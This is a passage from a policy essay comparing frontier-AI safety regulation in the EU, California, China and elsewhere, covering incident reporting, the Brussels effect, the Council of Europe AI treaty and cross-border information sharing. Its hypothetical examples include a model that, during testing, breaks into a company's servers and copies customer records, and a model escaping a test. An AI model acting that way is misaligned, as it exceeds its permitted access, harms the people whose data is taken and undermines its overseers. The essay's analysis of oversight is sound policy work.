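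A developer could use the same tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control to support the EU's Model Report, California's public summary and the Korean risk assessment. It would need a full version for the AI Office and a redacted one for the public. The conclusions should be consistent, because a reassuring summary in California could become evidence of a false statement if the developer had called the same risk serious in its European report.

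The developer would need to do separate work for China, because the filing regime there tests mainly for prohibited content. It would probably need a version of the service with different filters. Leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so few of them face this problem.

Incidents are harder to handle with one document. Suppose that during a test a model breaks into a German company's servers and copies customer records, but nobody is hurt. The developer could write one factual account within five days and send it to every regulator. The report might be compulsory in the EU under the Commission's interpretation, though it is disputed whether the Act covers models still in testing. In California it would probably be voluntary under the present definition, so a company that reports only when it has to would not notify officials there.

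The developer can obey all these laws by following the strictest one, so they differ but don't conflict. They would conflict if one government prohibited what another required. For example, the American testing programme uses a classified benchmark. If officials classified a model's result, the developer might be unable to include it in the Model Report, where the EU code requires it. The code allows some redactions, but the AI Office would then be judging the model without what might be its most worrying test result.

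### Whether strict rules spread

Supporters of strict regulation often hope that one large market can raise standards everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A global company may find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. This seems to apply to frontier models, since a developer won't train a second one just to use a different safety process.

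Some evidence suggests that the rules are converging. Zhang and colleagues found that the EU's code and the laws of California and New York all rely on safety frameworks with capability thresholds. Chinese guidance lists some of the same dangers, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a similar voluntary framework, with "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that a model should not cross.

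But these similarities don't prove that EU law caused the change. Companies had published frameworks before the code existed, and legislators partly copied the companies. Companies also do less in practice than the documents call for. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. They also report that eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had not published the frameworks they promised.

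Strict rules can also weaken in the places that first adopted them. In February 2026, before the Commission could enforce the EU's duties, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems: a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors continue. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules, Britain wants an international agreement before it legislates, and the White House is trying to displace state laws.

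A company can also keep a model out of a strict market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a multimodal version of its Llama model from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Europeans then can't use the product and have little influence over how the company builds it.

The Brussels effect is most plausible for work that a developer does once per model, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or protecting the weights from theft. A company that has done this work for Europe has little reason to undo it elsewhere. The effect is weaker for anything the developer can vary by country, including release dates, safeguards on a public service and incident reports.

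### A treaty and a channel for confidential information

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. Those that do must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and have measures for assessing and reducing risks. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

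The treaty generally exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, but it covers testing that could interfere with human rights. It could therefore apply to a test in which a model reaches people's private data, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. But the treaty has no compute threshold, required test or fine. Each government can apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or take other appropriate measures to address them. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security. It could therefore give governments a common vocabulary and a forum for questioning each other, but a developer could not use it as a safety standard.

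Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have an agreement that protects it adequately. The AI Office could use this to warn a foreign regulator that a model had escaped from a test, or to compare the reports a developer had sent to each of them. The provision doesn't oblige anyone to share information, and it doesn't make a test that satisfies one regulator valid for another.

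It may also exclude the most useful partners. Britain's AI Security Institute has more testing experience than most regulators, but it isn't a regulator itself. California is a state, so its Office of Emergency Services might not qualify as a regulator of a "third country". According to Gluck's summary of SB 53, California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and agencies. The summary doesn't mention foreign regulators. For now, the simplest route is for the developer to consent to the exchange, and regulators could ask for that consent in advance.

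### What would show convergence

If a regulator accepted an evaluation that a developer had carried out for another country, that would be stronger evidence that the two countries' rules fit together than similar wording in their statutes. Two regulators can both require "adequate" testing and accept very different tests. The EU and the United States already recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, so a manufacturer doesn't always need two. For AI, officials could begin with a single test, such as whether a model helps novices with a laboratory task, and check whether different testing laboratories get the same result.

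A shared definition of a reportable incident would be another good sign that the rules fit together, especially if it included break-ins that injured nobody. Regulators could test the definition by checking whether each place would have required reports of the events of 2026, and by what date. If the EU adopted an international standard for testing general-purpose models and California's developers followed it in their frameworks, companies would share a testing method as well as a vocabulary. Longer delays before European releases, or weaker safeguards in countries without enforceable duties, would be evidence that the rules were diverging.
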